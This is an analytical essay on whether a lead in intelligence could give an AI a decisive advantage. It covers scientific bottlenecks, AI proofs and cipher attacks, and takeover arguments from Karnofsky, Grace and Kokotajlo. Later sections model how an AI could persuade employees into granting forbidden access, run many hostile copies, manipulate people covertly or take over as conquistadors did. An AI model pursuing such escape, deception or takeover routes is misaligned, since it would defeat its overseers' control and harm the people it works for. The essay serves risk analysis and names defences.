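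Barak appeared to concede more in *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (July 2026). An OpenAI model had refuted a roughly 80-year-old conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A summary of its reasoning was 125 pages long, and Barak wrote that the model could clearly "conceive and execute long-term plans". But in 2022 he and Edelman had counted a scientific paper as short-term work, because experts can judge it on its own merits. The refutation shows that AI can sustain a long chain of reasoning, which is different from running a company for ten years while competitors respond.

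Barak departs further from the original argument in another passage of the 2026 essay. He describes a contest as a game in which a much more intelligent player could predict the opponent's strategy, though not its random choices, and could use strategies the opponent didn't know existed. In 2022, he and Edelman saw little or no evidence that plans beyond human understanding would be useful in the real world. Barak now uses the possibility of such strategies as a reason to make sure that well-intentioned people have more computing power than those who would do harm.

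Days later, in *All Watched Over* (2026), Barak wrote that AI systems will become far more intelligent than people but that this doesn't settle who will rule. He worries that governments and companies will hand over control to AI because doing so brings them economic or military advantages. This wouldn't require an AI to plan better than humanity over decades, so the limits on long-range prediction would do little to prevent it. To protect against it, Barak proposes spreading access to AI widely and keeping human institutions in charge, which depends on choices that people have yet to make.

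## Scientific research: when thought is enough and when an experiment is needed

Barak and Edelman counted a scientific paper as short-term work because experts can judge it as soon as it is finished. That holds for a mathematical proof but not for a paper that proposes a new drug. The paper may take a week to write, but nobody knows whether the drug works until patients have taken it, which can add years. Greater intelligence would therefore speed up research less the more often the work has to wait for experimental results.

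### Amodei's five limits

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei of Anthropic imagines millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He expects its effect to fall somewhere between solving every scientific problem within days and adding very little. For each field, he proposes asking what the marginal return to intelligence is and what else is in short supply, since other shortages can limit what intelligence adds, just as an air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots.

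He lists five things that could hold such an AI back. One is the speed of the outside world: cells and animals grow and age at their own pace, and many experiments must be done in sequence because each builds on the last. Another is the need for data. Particle physicists have many ingenious theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them. A third is the intrinsic complexity of some systems, including chaotic ones that nobody can predict far ahead. The fourth is human constraints, such as laws on clinical trials and people's reluctance to change their habits. The last is physical law, which makes it impossible to travel faster than light or unstir a pudding.

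Amodei thinks physical law is the only absolute limit on intelligence. Over time, he writes, intelligence increasingly "routes around" the others. A clever enough biologist might learn from cells in a dish what used to require live animals, build the instrument that collects the missing data, or improve the way hospitals run trials. He guesses that AI could make the major discoveries in biology at least ten times as fast, which would fit 50 to 100 years of progress into five to ten. He is open to 1,000 years of progress in that time, but very sceptical of 100 years in one. Many experiments can run side by side, but some have to run in sequence, and very few rounds fit into a year.

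Amodei's evidence for high returns is that a small number of researchers make most of the important discoveries, often several each, and that many of these discoveries could have been made years earlier. But one success also brings a scientist money, staff and equipment for the next, which weakens the first point. As an example of the second, he cites CRISPR, a bacterial defence against viruses that biologists turned into a tool for editing genes. They had known of it since the 1980s but took another 25 years to see how to use it.

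Part of that delay came from a lack of data. The Spanish microbiologist Francisco Mojica worked out what CRISPR was for by comparing odd stretches of bacterial DNA with public databases, where some of them matched the DNA of viruses. When biologists first noticed CRISPR in 1987, those databases held very few viral genomes, so even a superintelligence couldn't have found the match. By the early 2000s, anyone who searched could have found it. Journals then rejected Mojica's paper for about two years before it was published in 2005. Greater intelligence might have saved some of those later years, but it could hardly have shortened the first ten.

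### Problems that contain their own answers

In pure mathematics the axioms already determine the answer, so none of the delays in Amodei's biological examples apply. The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns the zeta function. For numbers $s$ greater than 1, this is the sum

$$\zeta(s) = 1 + \frac{1}{2^s} + \frac{1}{3^s} + \frac{1}{4^s} + \dots$$

and mathematicians extend it to complex numbers. Apart from some well-understood exceptions, the hypothesis places every point where the function equals zero on a single straight line. The positions of those points govern how far the number of primes strays from the usual estimates.

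On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's model Claude. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) describes about six weeks of work in which he steered the search and Claude proposed and developed arguments, taking on more of the task over time. Alpöge says Claude far outpaced him near the end, and he doesn't yet understand all of the proof.

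The proof runs to 17 million lines in 175,187 files, far more than anyone could check by hand. But Alpöge released it in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step, and the Lean community certified it the next day. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the community ran several independent checkers, two of which have been formally proved unable to accept a false argument. So in this field a very capable reasoner needs no new observations and can get a reliable verdict on its work within hours.

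It is harder to say how far this puts AI ahead of people. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* notes that Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. It also describes a rival 900-page draft by Alessandro Maria Masullo, who worked without AI and had shown it to other mathematicians months before. They are still checking it. If it holds up, a person could solve even this problem without AI, and the AI's advantage here was speed.

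The number of results is better evidence of a large lead. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* reports that people have solved hundreds of long-standing problems with AI since September, an unprecedented rate. In October, an OpenAI model proved one of them, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. The Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating says that proof used many ideas that people had toyed with but hadn't had the courage, foresight or mental capacity to put together. He says the approach in the proof of the full hypothesis looks completely different at first glance.

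Cryptography is a similar case, with more direct consequences for a contest. HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a method for checking that a message comes from its claimed sender. It was a candidate for an American standard that would resist quantum computers, and had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. Its full specification was public, so an attacker could look for a flaw without secret information. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the model Claude Mythos Preview found one in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. The researcher who worked with it was not an expert in this kind of cryptography.

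HAWK relies on the difficulty of a problem about lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions. Earlier researchers had proved that a certain hidden symmetry would make an attack possible, but they had not shown whether an attacker could find one in HAWK's lattice. Mythos found such a symmetry. One of its agents had dismissed the idea as infeasible, but another kept working on it. This reduced the expected work of recovering a key in the smallest version from $2^{64}$ steps to $2^{38}$, a factor of about 67 million. Larger keys still can't be recovered in practice, but they would have to double in size to regain their intended strength.

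The same model also sped up an attack on a weakened version of AES, a cipher that protects much of the world's internet traffic, by a factor of 200 to 800. Better thinking reduced the computation but not the amount of data the attack needs. The defender must still encrypt $2^{105}$ messages, which would take more than a trillion years at a trillion messages a second.

Mythos also reduced the amount of data needed to attack LEA, a cipher for small devices. The best earlier attack on 13 of the cipher's 24 rounds required $2^{98}$ pairs of messages. Mythos's attack needs fewer than about $2^{30}$ messages and runs in under an hour on a desktop computer, though Anthropic is still working out the exact figures. So the amount of data needed to solve a problem depends partly on the method. If a method doesn't extract everything the data contain, a better one may need less.

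The LEA attack is also easier to check than the AES attack, because anyone can choose a random LEA key and see whether the attack recovers it. Nobody can run the AES attack, so two Anthropic researchers spent nearly a month gaining confidence in what Mythos had found in a week.

### When a computer or a patient has to answer

Some research needs experiments but can run them on a computer, which places it between a proof and a drug trial. Research on AI is the most important example, because Felten's argument about self-improvement depends on how hard it is to design better machines. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) describes a system built by the company Sakana AI that carries out such research from an initial idea to a draft paper and a simulated review. Finishing a paper doesn't show that the idea was good. A harder test would be to give a model a generous budget for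 experiments and ask it to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently devised and the model had not seen.

If a model fell far short on such a test, slow experiments couldn't be the main reason. Nor could a lack of room for improvement, since people would already have found something better. The model might lack good ideas, or the judgement to choose among them. Skill at mathematics may or may not carry over. *Understanding AI* suggests that proving the Riemann hypothesis resembles the mathematical work of making AI models more capable, in which case AI progress could soon speed up, but adds that nobody knows for sure.

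The delay in developing a new drug comes entirely from work done outside the computer. According to Luuk, making a candidate molecule takes days to weeks, toxicity tests take weeks to months, clinical trials take years, and watching for long-term effects takes decades. A three-year trial takes over 400 times as long as Mythos spent on HAWK.

Amodei blames bureaucracy for some of the slowness of trials, but thinks a lot of it comes from testing drugs that barely work. By the sample-size rule for biased coins, a trial needs roughly four times as many patients to detect an effect half as large, so a drug with four times the effect would need about a sixteenth as many. Designing better drugs is therefore one way greater intelligence could shorten trials. Researchers would still have to wait for side effects that take two years to appear.

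Amodei's example of a fast approval is the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19, which took nine months and, he thinks, could have taken about two. Those vaccines were unusually quick to test because the disease was spreading so fast that within months many more people had fallen ill in the unvaccinated group than in the vaccinated one. A treatment for a disease that damages the lungs slowly would take longer to test, unless researchers found an early sign in the body that reliably predicts the later damage. A superintelligence would be well suited to finding such a sign, but researchers would still have to follow patients until the damage appeared to show that the sign is reliable.

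If ideas become easy to produce while tests stay slow, untested ideas should pile up, but a longer backlog isn't necessarily a loss. A laboratory that can test ten ideas a year is better off if its best ten are better than before. In an interview published as *Google on how AI will extend researchers* (Buntz, 2025), Annalisa Pawlosky, who works on Google's AI co-scientist, says that an AI can produce thousands of ideas, more than a laboratory can test, so the constraint is shifting from running experiments to choosing them. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* recommends choosing by an idea's plausibility, the cost of testing it and how much the result would reduce uncertainty. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls validation of AI-generated ideas the biggest question for science funders.

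### A formula for choosing what to test

Luuk's model of hypothesis search puts that choice into a formula. Let $r$ be the fraction of hypotheses in the pool that are productive, and $b$ the researcher's intelligence, meaning the probability of picking the best one. Otherwise, the researcher picks at random and succeeds with probability $r$. The chance that a given test succeeds is therefore

$$\pi(b) = b + (1-b)\,r$$

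If the pool stays the same, the average number of tests until the first success is $1/\pi(b)$. When two researchers with scores $b_1$ and $b_2$ take equally long over each test, the first is faster by a factor of

$$M = \frac{\pi(b_1)}{\pi(b_2)} = \frac{b_1 + (1-b_1)\,r}{b_2 + (1-b_2)\,r}$$

For example, a superintelligence might have $b_1 = 0.9$ and an ordinary researcher $b_2 = 0.1$. If hardly any hypotheses are productive, $r$ is close to 0 and $M$ is close to $0.9/0.1 = 9$. If a quarter are productive, $M = 0.925/0.325$, or about 2.8. If all are productive, $M$ is 1, because even a blind choice succeeds.

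Luuk also simulated a longer project in which some discoveries make others possible. A perfect chooser ($b = 1$) needed 902 time units on average when each test took 100 units, and 9.4 when each took one. The two settings differed slightly in other ways, but in both the project took about as long as nine tests. The perfect chooser wasted no tests, and nearly all of its time went on tests it couldn't avoid.

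This account clearly explains why a brilliant researcher might still be slow. If nine results have to come one after another and each takes a month, nobody will finish in less than nine months. The ceiling on $M$, however, follows from how Luuk scores intelligence. The score is a probability and can't exceed 1, so if an ordinary researcher scores 0.1, no mind can be more than ten times as fast. Luuk chose 0.1 for the simulation and didn't measure it, and a score of 0.001 would allow a thousandfold advantage.

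The model also keeps $b$ the same no matter how rare good hypotheses are. Luuk cites an estimate of $10^{33}$ possible drug-like molecules. An ordinary chemist in the model would pick the best of them on one try in ten, which no real chemist could do. Suppose researchers narrow the pool with clues. One molecule in a million works, and each clue lets an ordinary chemist discard half of the useless ones and a better chemist discard nine-tenths. After three clues, the ordinary chemist has about 125,000 candidates left and the better one about 1,000, so the better chemist is about 125 times as fast. Another clue would widen the gap. These numbers are invented, as Luuk's are, but the reasoning is ordinary, and the better chemist's advantage has no ceiling of nine.

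### Better experiments

Luuk also makes the strong assumption that each test uses a fixed amount of resources and settles a single hypothesis. If exactly one of 1,000 blood samples contains a virus and a laboratory test takes a day, a technician who tests one sample a day will need about 500 days on average. In Luuk's model, someone with no idea which sample is infected has a score of $b = 0$ and can do no better.

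But a clever technician could number the samples from 0 to 999 in binary, which takes ten digits, and set out ten tubes. The technician puts a drop from every sample whose first digit is 1 into the first tube, a drop from every sample whose second digit is 1 into the second, and so on, then tests all ten tubes on the same day. Writing 1 for each positive tube and 0 for each negative one gives the number of the infected sample. This method cuts the search from 500 days to one, even though the technician has no hunch about which sample is infected.

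By Shannon's measure, testing one sample out of 1,000 yields about 0.011 bits on average, while each tube of mixed samples yields nearly one bit. Luuk acknowledges that real experiments can yield more information than his, but argues that richer results would only reduce the number of tests by a constant factor. In this example, the saving from mixing grows with the number of samples, so a million samples would need 20 tubes instead of half a million separate tests. The method only works when samples can be mixed without spoiling the test. For example, a doctor who gave one patient twenty experimental drugs couldn't learn which of them helped.

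*Asking the right question is key to AI discovery* (2026) provides evidence that AI systems gain from choosing experiments well. It asked language models to find the law behind a simulated system with three variables. The law included a narrow peak that early measurements could easily miss. When they missed it, the best smooth curves agreed across the unmeasured gap, so the data gave no reason to measure there, and the usual preference for simple equations counted against adding a peak. Claude Sonnet 5.5 found the true law in all ten trials in which it took at least three measurements across the peak, so its difficulty was in deciding to measure there. The suggested remedy is to spread early experiments across wide unmeasured gaps, then concentrate on anything odd.

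In reply to some of these points, Luuk says that a new experimental method also takes time to test, and that running tests in parallel produces more results without making any single one arrive sooner. Both replies are correct, but neither justifies assuming that the time per test is fixed. Suppose a project needs nine tests of 100 days each. If someone first spends 200 days on an instrument that cuts each test to ten days, the project takes 290 days instead of 900. Luuk concedes that better instruments could make later tests much faster and that the simulation leaves this out.

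Parallel tests save time only to the extent that discoveries are independent of one another. If each test takes 100 days, nine laboratories can answer nine independent questions in 100 days, but they still need 900 if each question can be asked only after the previous one is answered. Amodei thinks that many of biology's major discoveries, perhaps most, are independent. If so, his forecast for the field as a whole could still be right even though any one drug takes years.

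### When old measurements will do

Protein folding is the best-known case in which computation replaced experiments. To find a protein's shape, a laboratory traditionally had to purify the protein, crystallize it and study the crystal with X-rays, which could take months or years. AlphaFold predicts the shape from the protein's chemical sequence, usually within minutes or hours. In *Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed*, an essay on research at Google DeepMind, Kohli (2026) presents protein folding as one of science's "root node" problems, whose solution opens up many others.

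AlphaFold learned from more than 100,000 protein structures that laboratories had already measured, so its success relied on past experiments. It can predict the shapes of proteins nobody has measured because the same physical and evolutionary constraints apply to them. A predicted shape can suggest which molecule might stick to a protein in the lungs. It doesn't show whether blocking that protein will help a patient breathe, because the structures AlphaFold trained on contain no information about how patients respond.

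As of late 2026, AI agents are still weak at a more general version of this task. *From Scientific Observations to Mechanisms* (2026) gave agents existing observations and asked them to propose the underlying mechanism. The best combination, which used GPT-5.6 Sol, fell short of one set of reference explanations by 22.7 points on easy tasks and 32.1 on hard ones. Giving two other models a library of scientific guidance cut their working time by 10% to 18% but did not consistently improve their explanations. Old data may hold many undiscovered mechanisms, but current agents miss a good part of what the data contain.

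Sometimes the data needed to answer a question don't exist yet, as was the case with the Higgs boson. Physicists predicted the particle in 1964, but their theory didn't fix its mass, so nobody could calculate exactly where to look. No accelerator in the 1960s was powerful enough to produce it, so no measurement could settle whether it existed. Physicists detected it in 2012 at CERN, using a collider in a 27-kilometre tunnel. A superintelligence might have designed such a machine decades sooner, but someone would still have had to build it to find out whether the particle existed.

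Luuk uses the Higgs boson to argue that reasoning produces knowledge only once an experiment has confirmed it. That standard is sensible for physics but too strict for a contest. An agent that must choose between two designs for a weapon or a vaccine doesn't need to be certain which one works. If it is right 80% of the time and can tolerate some failures, it may do very well without the confirming experiment.

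### A race between laboratories

Slow experiments delay all the rivals in a race for a discovery, but may do little to help the slower thinker. Suppose two sides are looking for the same discovery, each tests one hypothesis a month, and good hypotheses are very rare. In Luuk's model, a side with a score of 0.9 has a 90% chance of success each month, and a side with 0.1 has a 10% chance. The first side makes the discovery alone in 89% of such races, both make it in the same month in 10%, and the second side makes it alone in about 1%.

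Equipment helps much more. If the second side has 22 laboratories that choose their hypotheses independently, the chance that at least one succeeds in a given month is $1 - 0.9^{22}$, or about 90%, the same as its rival's. The laboratories would lose much of this benefit if they all followed the same mistaken theory. But people own nearly all laboratories, and an AI acting against their wishes would start with none.

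An AI would depend much less on other people's equipment when attacking software or ciphers, where a test needs only a computer. In biology or engineering, it would have to hire, persuade or deceive people to run its experiments, and any of them could become suspicious and stop. A lead in intelligence could therefore turn into power fastest in attacks on software and ciphers, and the attack on HAWK cost less than many laboratory instruments. Defenders can also search for weaknesses this way. Anthropic's researchers found HAWK's weakness while it was still a candidate, before anyone's security depended on it, and its designers can run the same kind of search on whatever they propose next.

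## From an edge to a decisive advantage: persuasion, numbers and conquest

A more intelligent side may make a discovery first, but to gain power over others it still has to turn that discovery into money, weapons or followers, and stay ahead while its rivals respond. Takahashi (2023), in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, calls an advantage decisive only if its holder has an effective answer to every move that opponents could make. An ordinary edge starts far short of that, but it could compound, or an agent could add to it by thinking faster, running many copies of itself, choosing which conflicts to enter and surviving early defeats.

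### Compounding and imitation

Suppose two rivals start out equal, and the wealth, computing power or following of one grows by 10% a year while the other's grows by 15%. After $t$ years, the faster one is ahead by a factor of

$$\left(\frac{1.15}{1.10}\right)^t \approx e^{0.0445\,t}$$

| Years | Lead if the slower rival never copies | Lead if it closes a tenth of the gap each year |
|---|---|---|
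| 10 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| 20 | 2.4 | 1.5 |
| 50 | 9 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 85 | 1.6 |

The middle column assumes that both growth rates last, that the slower rival never learns what the faster one is doing right, and that nobody attacks the leader or stops trading with it. In the right-hand column, the slower rival copies enough each year to close a tenth of the gap, measured on a logarithmic scale. The lead stops growing when a year's copying cancels a year's faster growth, which happens when the leader is $e^{0.0445/0.1}$, or about 1.6, times the rival's size. Retaliation also matters, because a leader 1.6 times the size of each rival is still smaller than two of them together.

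Compounding is also slow for anyone who starts small. An agent with a millionth of its rivals' resources would need about 310 years to catch up at these growth rates. If its resources doubled every year while theirs grew by 10%, it would need about 23 years. It would also have to keep finding good investments and hide its methods from anyone who might copy them. Finding good investments takes fresh information about markets and suppliers.

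*Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, a student dissertation (Wu, 2022), adds that rivals need only a countermeasure, not equal capability, and that a countermeasure usually takes less time to develop than the means to dominate everyone. Wu's example is the atomic bomb. Scientists discovered nuclear fission in 1938 and the United States tested a bomb in 1945, but it did not gain control of the world, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. However, the United States never tried to use its four-year monopoly to conquer everyone else, which weakens the example because nobody knows how far it could have gone.

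Takahashi describes how, conversely, a side that gets ahead by luck could keep its lead for good if it makes that lead decisive before the others catch up. The outcome then depends on whether the leader can use its advantage faster than its rivals can copy or block it.

### Speed

An agent that thinks a hundred times as fast as its opponent can do about four days' worth of thinking in an hour. That is a great help in a cyberattack, where the defender may need hours to notice a break-in and decide what to do. But the agent still receives only an hour's worth of new facts in that hour. And if a tenth of the time a plan takes is spent waiting for deliveries, experiments or other people's decisions, even infinitely fast thinking can make the plan only ten times as fast.

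Takahashi doubts that a small lead in speed or prediction would be enough for a decisive advantage. An agent can outmanoeuvre an opponent by prediction only if it sees further ahead than the opponent's reaction time plus any delay in the agent's own signals. Many problems need exponentially more computation as they grow. If each further step ahead takes ten times as much work, an agent with a thousand times the computing power can see only three steps further. Takahashi concludes that an agent would need orders of magnitude more computing power than anyone else to be sure of dominating them.

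The games of Hex show a weakness in this argument. A Hex player's rating also grows only with the logarithm of its computation, yet a player with ten times as much computation as its opponent wins about 18 games out of 19. Seeing a few steps further ahead than an opponent can be enough to win. However, Hex players see the whole board, while Takahashi considers agents who have incomplete information about each other and their surroundings.

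### Hundreds of millions of copies

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), Holden Karnofsky, who then co-led the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, argued that AI wouldn't need to be superintelligent to overpower humanity. Training the first human-level AI would take so much computing power that its makers could use the same machines to run several hundred million copies for about a year. The copies could earn or steal money, recruit human helpers and set up computing sites that people couldn't easily shut down. If they were all hostile, humanity would face something like a new country with a huge, skilled workforce.

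The arithmetic is simple. Suppose training takes $10^{30}$ operations and a copy uses $10^{14}$ operations a second. A year has about $3.2 \times 10^7$ seconds, so the same computation would run

$$\frac{10^{30}}{10^{14} \times 3.2\times10^{7}} \approx 3\times10^{8}$$

copies for a year. The result depends on training being very expensive compared with running a copy. If training took $10^{26}$ operations and the running cost stayed the same, the number would be about 30,000. That would still be a formidable number of hackers, but it would not be a country.

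Copies also need chips and electricity, which people own and can switch off. The copies share the same blind spots, so a thousand attempts may amount to only a few independent ones. Takahashi adds that copies in different places can't coordinate instantly, because signals take time to travel and a distributed system can't guarantee quick agreement. These delays matter in a fight decided in milliseconds but hardly at all in a campaign that lasts months.

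In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, disputed the underlying assumption. She wrote that intelligence helps an agent gain power, but so do money, allies, social standing and a reputation for honesty, and she knew of no reason why a lead in intelligence should outweigh a deficit in all of these. Elephants are far more intelligent than gnats but don't rule them. Among people, the largest differences in power don't seem to follow differences in intelligence, which fits the Swedish data on political and business leaders.

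The elephant comparison is poor because elephants have nothing to gain from ruling gnats. People wanted land, and they took it from almost every large animal that lived on it. Grace anticipated the objection that people are too alike for the advantages of intelligence to show, and pointed out that in some skills, such as chess, the best people are enormously better than mediocre ones, but even the best chess players can't make copies of themselves. A reader of Patel's essay on power argued that an AI could combine a great physicist's understanding with a politician's feel for people, in thousands of instances that all pursue the same goal. No human has had that combination, so we can't rule it out by studying human careers.

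Karnofsky and Grace disagree less than their titles suggest. Grace says that how much thinking hostile AIs would do, compared with people and the machines that people control, is an open empirical question. Karnofsky's argument is frightening only if most of the AI copies are hostile. People might run far more AI systems than a hostile AI could, and use them to watch for trouble. But many of those systems might be copies of the same model, and if its training made one copy hostile, it may have made the others hostile too.

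### Persuading people to help

An agent with no laboratories, money or army could gain power by persuading people to use theirs on its behalf. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, measured how well current AI persuades people in four experiments with 6,923 participants. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, typically for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them former world champions, who chose the proposals, had three weeks' notice and competed for cash.

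| Persuader | Average shift compared with a neutral chat |
|---|---|
| Randomly recruited people | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching with the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

In the fourth experiment, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, professional fundraisers increased the average donation by about 7 pence and the AI increased it by about 21 pence. Based on these results, the paper's revised version describes the AI as more than three times as effective, up from nearly three times in the June 2026 version. The ratio is uncertain because the fundraisers' true effect could plausibly be from 1.5 to 11.6 pence, but the AI's lead of about 15 pence is well established.

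In these experiments, the AI seems to have won mainly through speed and volume rather than unusual insight into the other person. Debaters took a minute and a half to write a message of about 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters and made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, and people could barely tell which persuaders were making things up.

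The effect also faded. Five to ten months later, the AI's 12.9-point shift had shrunk to 1.9 points, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A campaign that needed lasting support would have to keep talking to people.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use for eight weeks. For one group, the chatbot covertly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. This moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had a single, openly persuasive conversation, which moved opinion by 21 points. Because the covert chatbot had to wait for the subject to come up, the difference is better evidence of the value of people's attention than of the AI's skill.

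Getting that attention is difficult. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, reports that one campaign in the 2026 American midterm elections sent voters messages from a chatbot, and only 1.7% replied. At that rate, messaging 100,000 people would lead to about 1,700 conversations, which would change about 360 minds even if each had the full 21-point effect. A covert chatbot that all 100,000 people already used would change about 1,000 minds, despite having a far weaker effect on each person. This would require control of a popular chatbot, so its makers, or an AI that had taken over their systems, would be in a much better position than an outsider.

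Tadepalli also notes that Republicans paid for about 90% of the AI-generated advertising in those elections, yet the polls underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races. This is weak evidence, since many other things influence an election, but it makes a huge, hidden effect of AI advertising less likely.

An AI doesn't have to win the attention of people who have already given it a task. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 professional analysts to evaluate a policy with the help of an AI agent. At each of four decisions about the method, a coin toss determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour. The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time. When they justified their choices afterwards, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, and only 15% mentioned the agent. Both options were reasonable, so the study doesn't show that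 an agent could talk experts into something harmful. But an AI might not need to do that if it could sway thousands of close decisions in its favour.

These results suggest that current AI can't reliably change most people's minds in one conversation, and that influence on the public depends heavily on reach. They don't establish an upper limit on manipulation. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect, from manipulation, which deceives them. The experiments included false claims, but none tested blackmail, bribery or months of false friendship.

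An AI that wanted to escape its makers' control would also need to persuade far fewer people than a political campaign does. Suppose it has a 5% chance of talking any given employee into granting forbidden access. If it approaches 20 employees and their decisions are independent, the chance that at least one agrees is $1-0.95^{20}$, or about 64%. If the employees work in ten pairs and both members of a pair have to agree, the chance falls to about 2.5%. The AI would do better if it knew which employees were lonely, greedy or in debt, and worse if the first one it approached reported it.

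Two other defences look promising, though both require someone to know that the persuasion is happening. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) describes an experiment in which people who saw the chatbot's actual instructions to persuade them were less persuaded on all 60 issues tested, whereas a simple label made little difference. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues found in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026) that AI could strengthen belief in conspiracy theories about as easily as weaken it, but that a later correction reversed the damage.

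### Small forces and large empires

*Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) makes the best-known historical argument that a small edge can become decisive. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men and captured the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, two years later. Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers and took its emperor hostage. Afonso de Albuquerque, usually with about a thousand men, had seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal by 1513. Kokotajlo, who says he is not a historian, thinks they succeeded because they combined somewhat better technology with strategic and diplomatic cunning. He concludes that an AI that is better than its rivals, but not overwhelmingly so, might also take over from a tiny base.

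In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he describes conquest as a diplomatic process. A conqueror can fight a few enemies at a time, because each victory brings allies for the next battle. By the final assault on Tenochtitlan, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and at least 80,000 local allies, many from Tlaxcala, a state that had long resisted the Aztecs. Cortés could choose his fights because he learned who hated whom. He learned much of this through Malintzin, an enslaved woman who spoke Maya and Nahuatl, the Aztecs' language.

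A simple model shows why the early fights matter most. Suppose a conqueror has a 60% chance of winning the first battle (odds of 3 to 2), and each victory brings enough allies to double the odds in the next one. If the conqueror keeps winning, the chances of victory in the next four battles are 75%, 86%, 92% and 96%. The chance of winning all five is about 34%, compared with 8% without new allies. Most of the danger comes at the beginning, so a defender's best opportunity is to stop the conqueror before the allies arrive. Kokotajlo notes that Cortés's men came close to annihilation several times.

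Historians and political scientists have challenged most parts of the story. *Germs and Steel, Not Guns, Aided Early Conquistadors*, a 2012 post on the blog Far Outliers, quotes Matthew Restall saying that guns helped little. Cannons were few and hard to move without roads, and gunpowder often got too damp to fire. Jason Sharman argues in *Myths of military revolution* that the military innovations usually credited with Europe's expansion were absent from its overseas expeditions. He puts more weight on Europeans' ability to win local support. In Asia, Europeans also had to defer to much stronger states, and Albuquerque took ports rather than empires.

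Disease is the most serious rival explanation. A StrategyPage review of Sharman's 2019 book notes that Europeans built large territorial empires in this period only in the Americas, where disease did more than military superiority. Smallpox had killed the Inca emperor and his heir before Pizarro arrived, and their deaths set off a civil war. After readers raised this point, Kokotajlo limited his conclusion to times of chaos, then withdrew the limit after reading three long histories. He argues that even an empire that had lost 90% of its people would have outnumbered the Spaniards many times over. But an epidemic also kills commanders and breaks up alliances, so an empire can lose much more than 90% of its ability to fight.

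Kokotajlo attributes the conquistadors' cunning to experience. The Spanish had already conquered the Canary Islands and much of the Caribbean, and Pizarro could copy Cortés's capture of an emperor, while the Incas had never dealt with such invaders. This experience gave the conquistadors an advantage in information, and they may have been no more intelligent than the people they defeated. Kokotajlo suggests that superior intelligence might give an AI the same benefits as experience, but we can't tell from these conquests whether it would.

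Kokotajlo predicted that he would find a third example from the same period, and he soon came across Albuquerque, but he was looking for conquerors who had succeeded. When asked about failures, he mentioned perhaps six to twelve expeditions in the Americas that found little and starved. Pánfilo de Narváez, who led the army that Cortés defeated in 1520, landed in Florida eight years later with about 300 men, of whom four survived. Albuquerque himself failed to take Aden, the port that guarded the Red Sea. If 20 expeditions each had a 10% chance of conquering an empire, two successes would be unsurprising, even though any given expedition would probably fail.

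The conquistadors' victories are weak evidence that any particular AI would succeed. But if many AI systems made independent attempts over the years, people would have to stop all of them.

### Beating rivals without mastering the world

Takahashi thinks an AI would have to predict its whole environment, including disturbances that nobody controls, to secure a decisive advantage. Cortés conquered the Aztec Empire without predicting nearly that much. He didn't foresee the smallpox epidemic, and nobody on either side understood it. Such limits on prediction apply to every side, so they protect the weaker side mainly when a single lucky result can decide the outcome.

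Keeping control of the world is much harder than defeating a rival. The Spanish governed through local rulers for a long time after 1521, and a participant in the discussion of Kokotajlo's talk pointed out that the last native rebellion in Mexico ended only in 1933. Another estimated that premodern empires rarely grew beyond about 60 million people, and that the Mongol empire, which exceeded that size, split within a generation. Slow communication and quarrelling heirs contributed to such collapses. An AI might have neither problem, but it would still need to know what billions of people were doing. If there were a 1% chance each year that some group broke free, the chance of at least one successful revolt in a century would be about 63%.

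People could still lose everything to an AI that couldn't rule the world for a century. Kokotajlo imagines a war between people who have AI advisers and people who don't, in which the first side wins and the advisers end up in charge. The advisers would need to be better than the other side's generals and trusted by their own side, which is a far lower standard than having an answer to every possible move. Spain and its successors took centuries to subdue the rest of Mexico, but that didn't help the Aztec nobles who lost Tenochtitlan in 1521.
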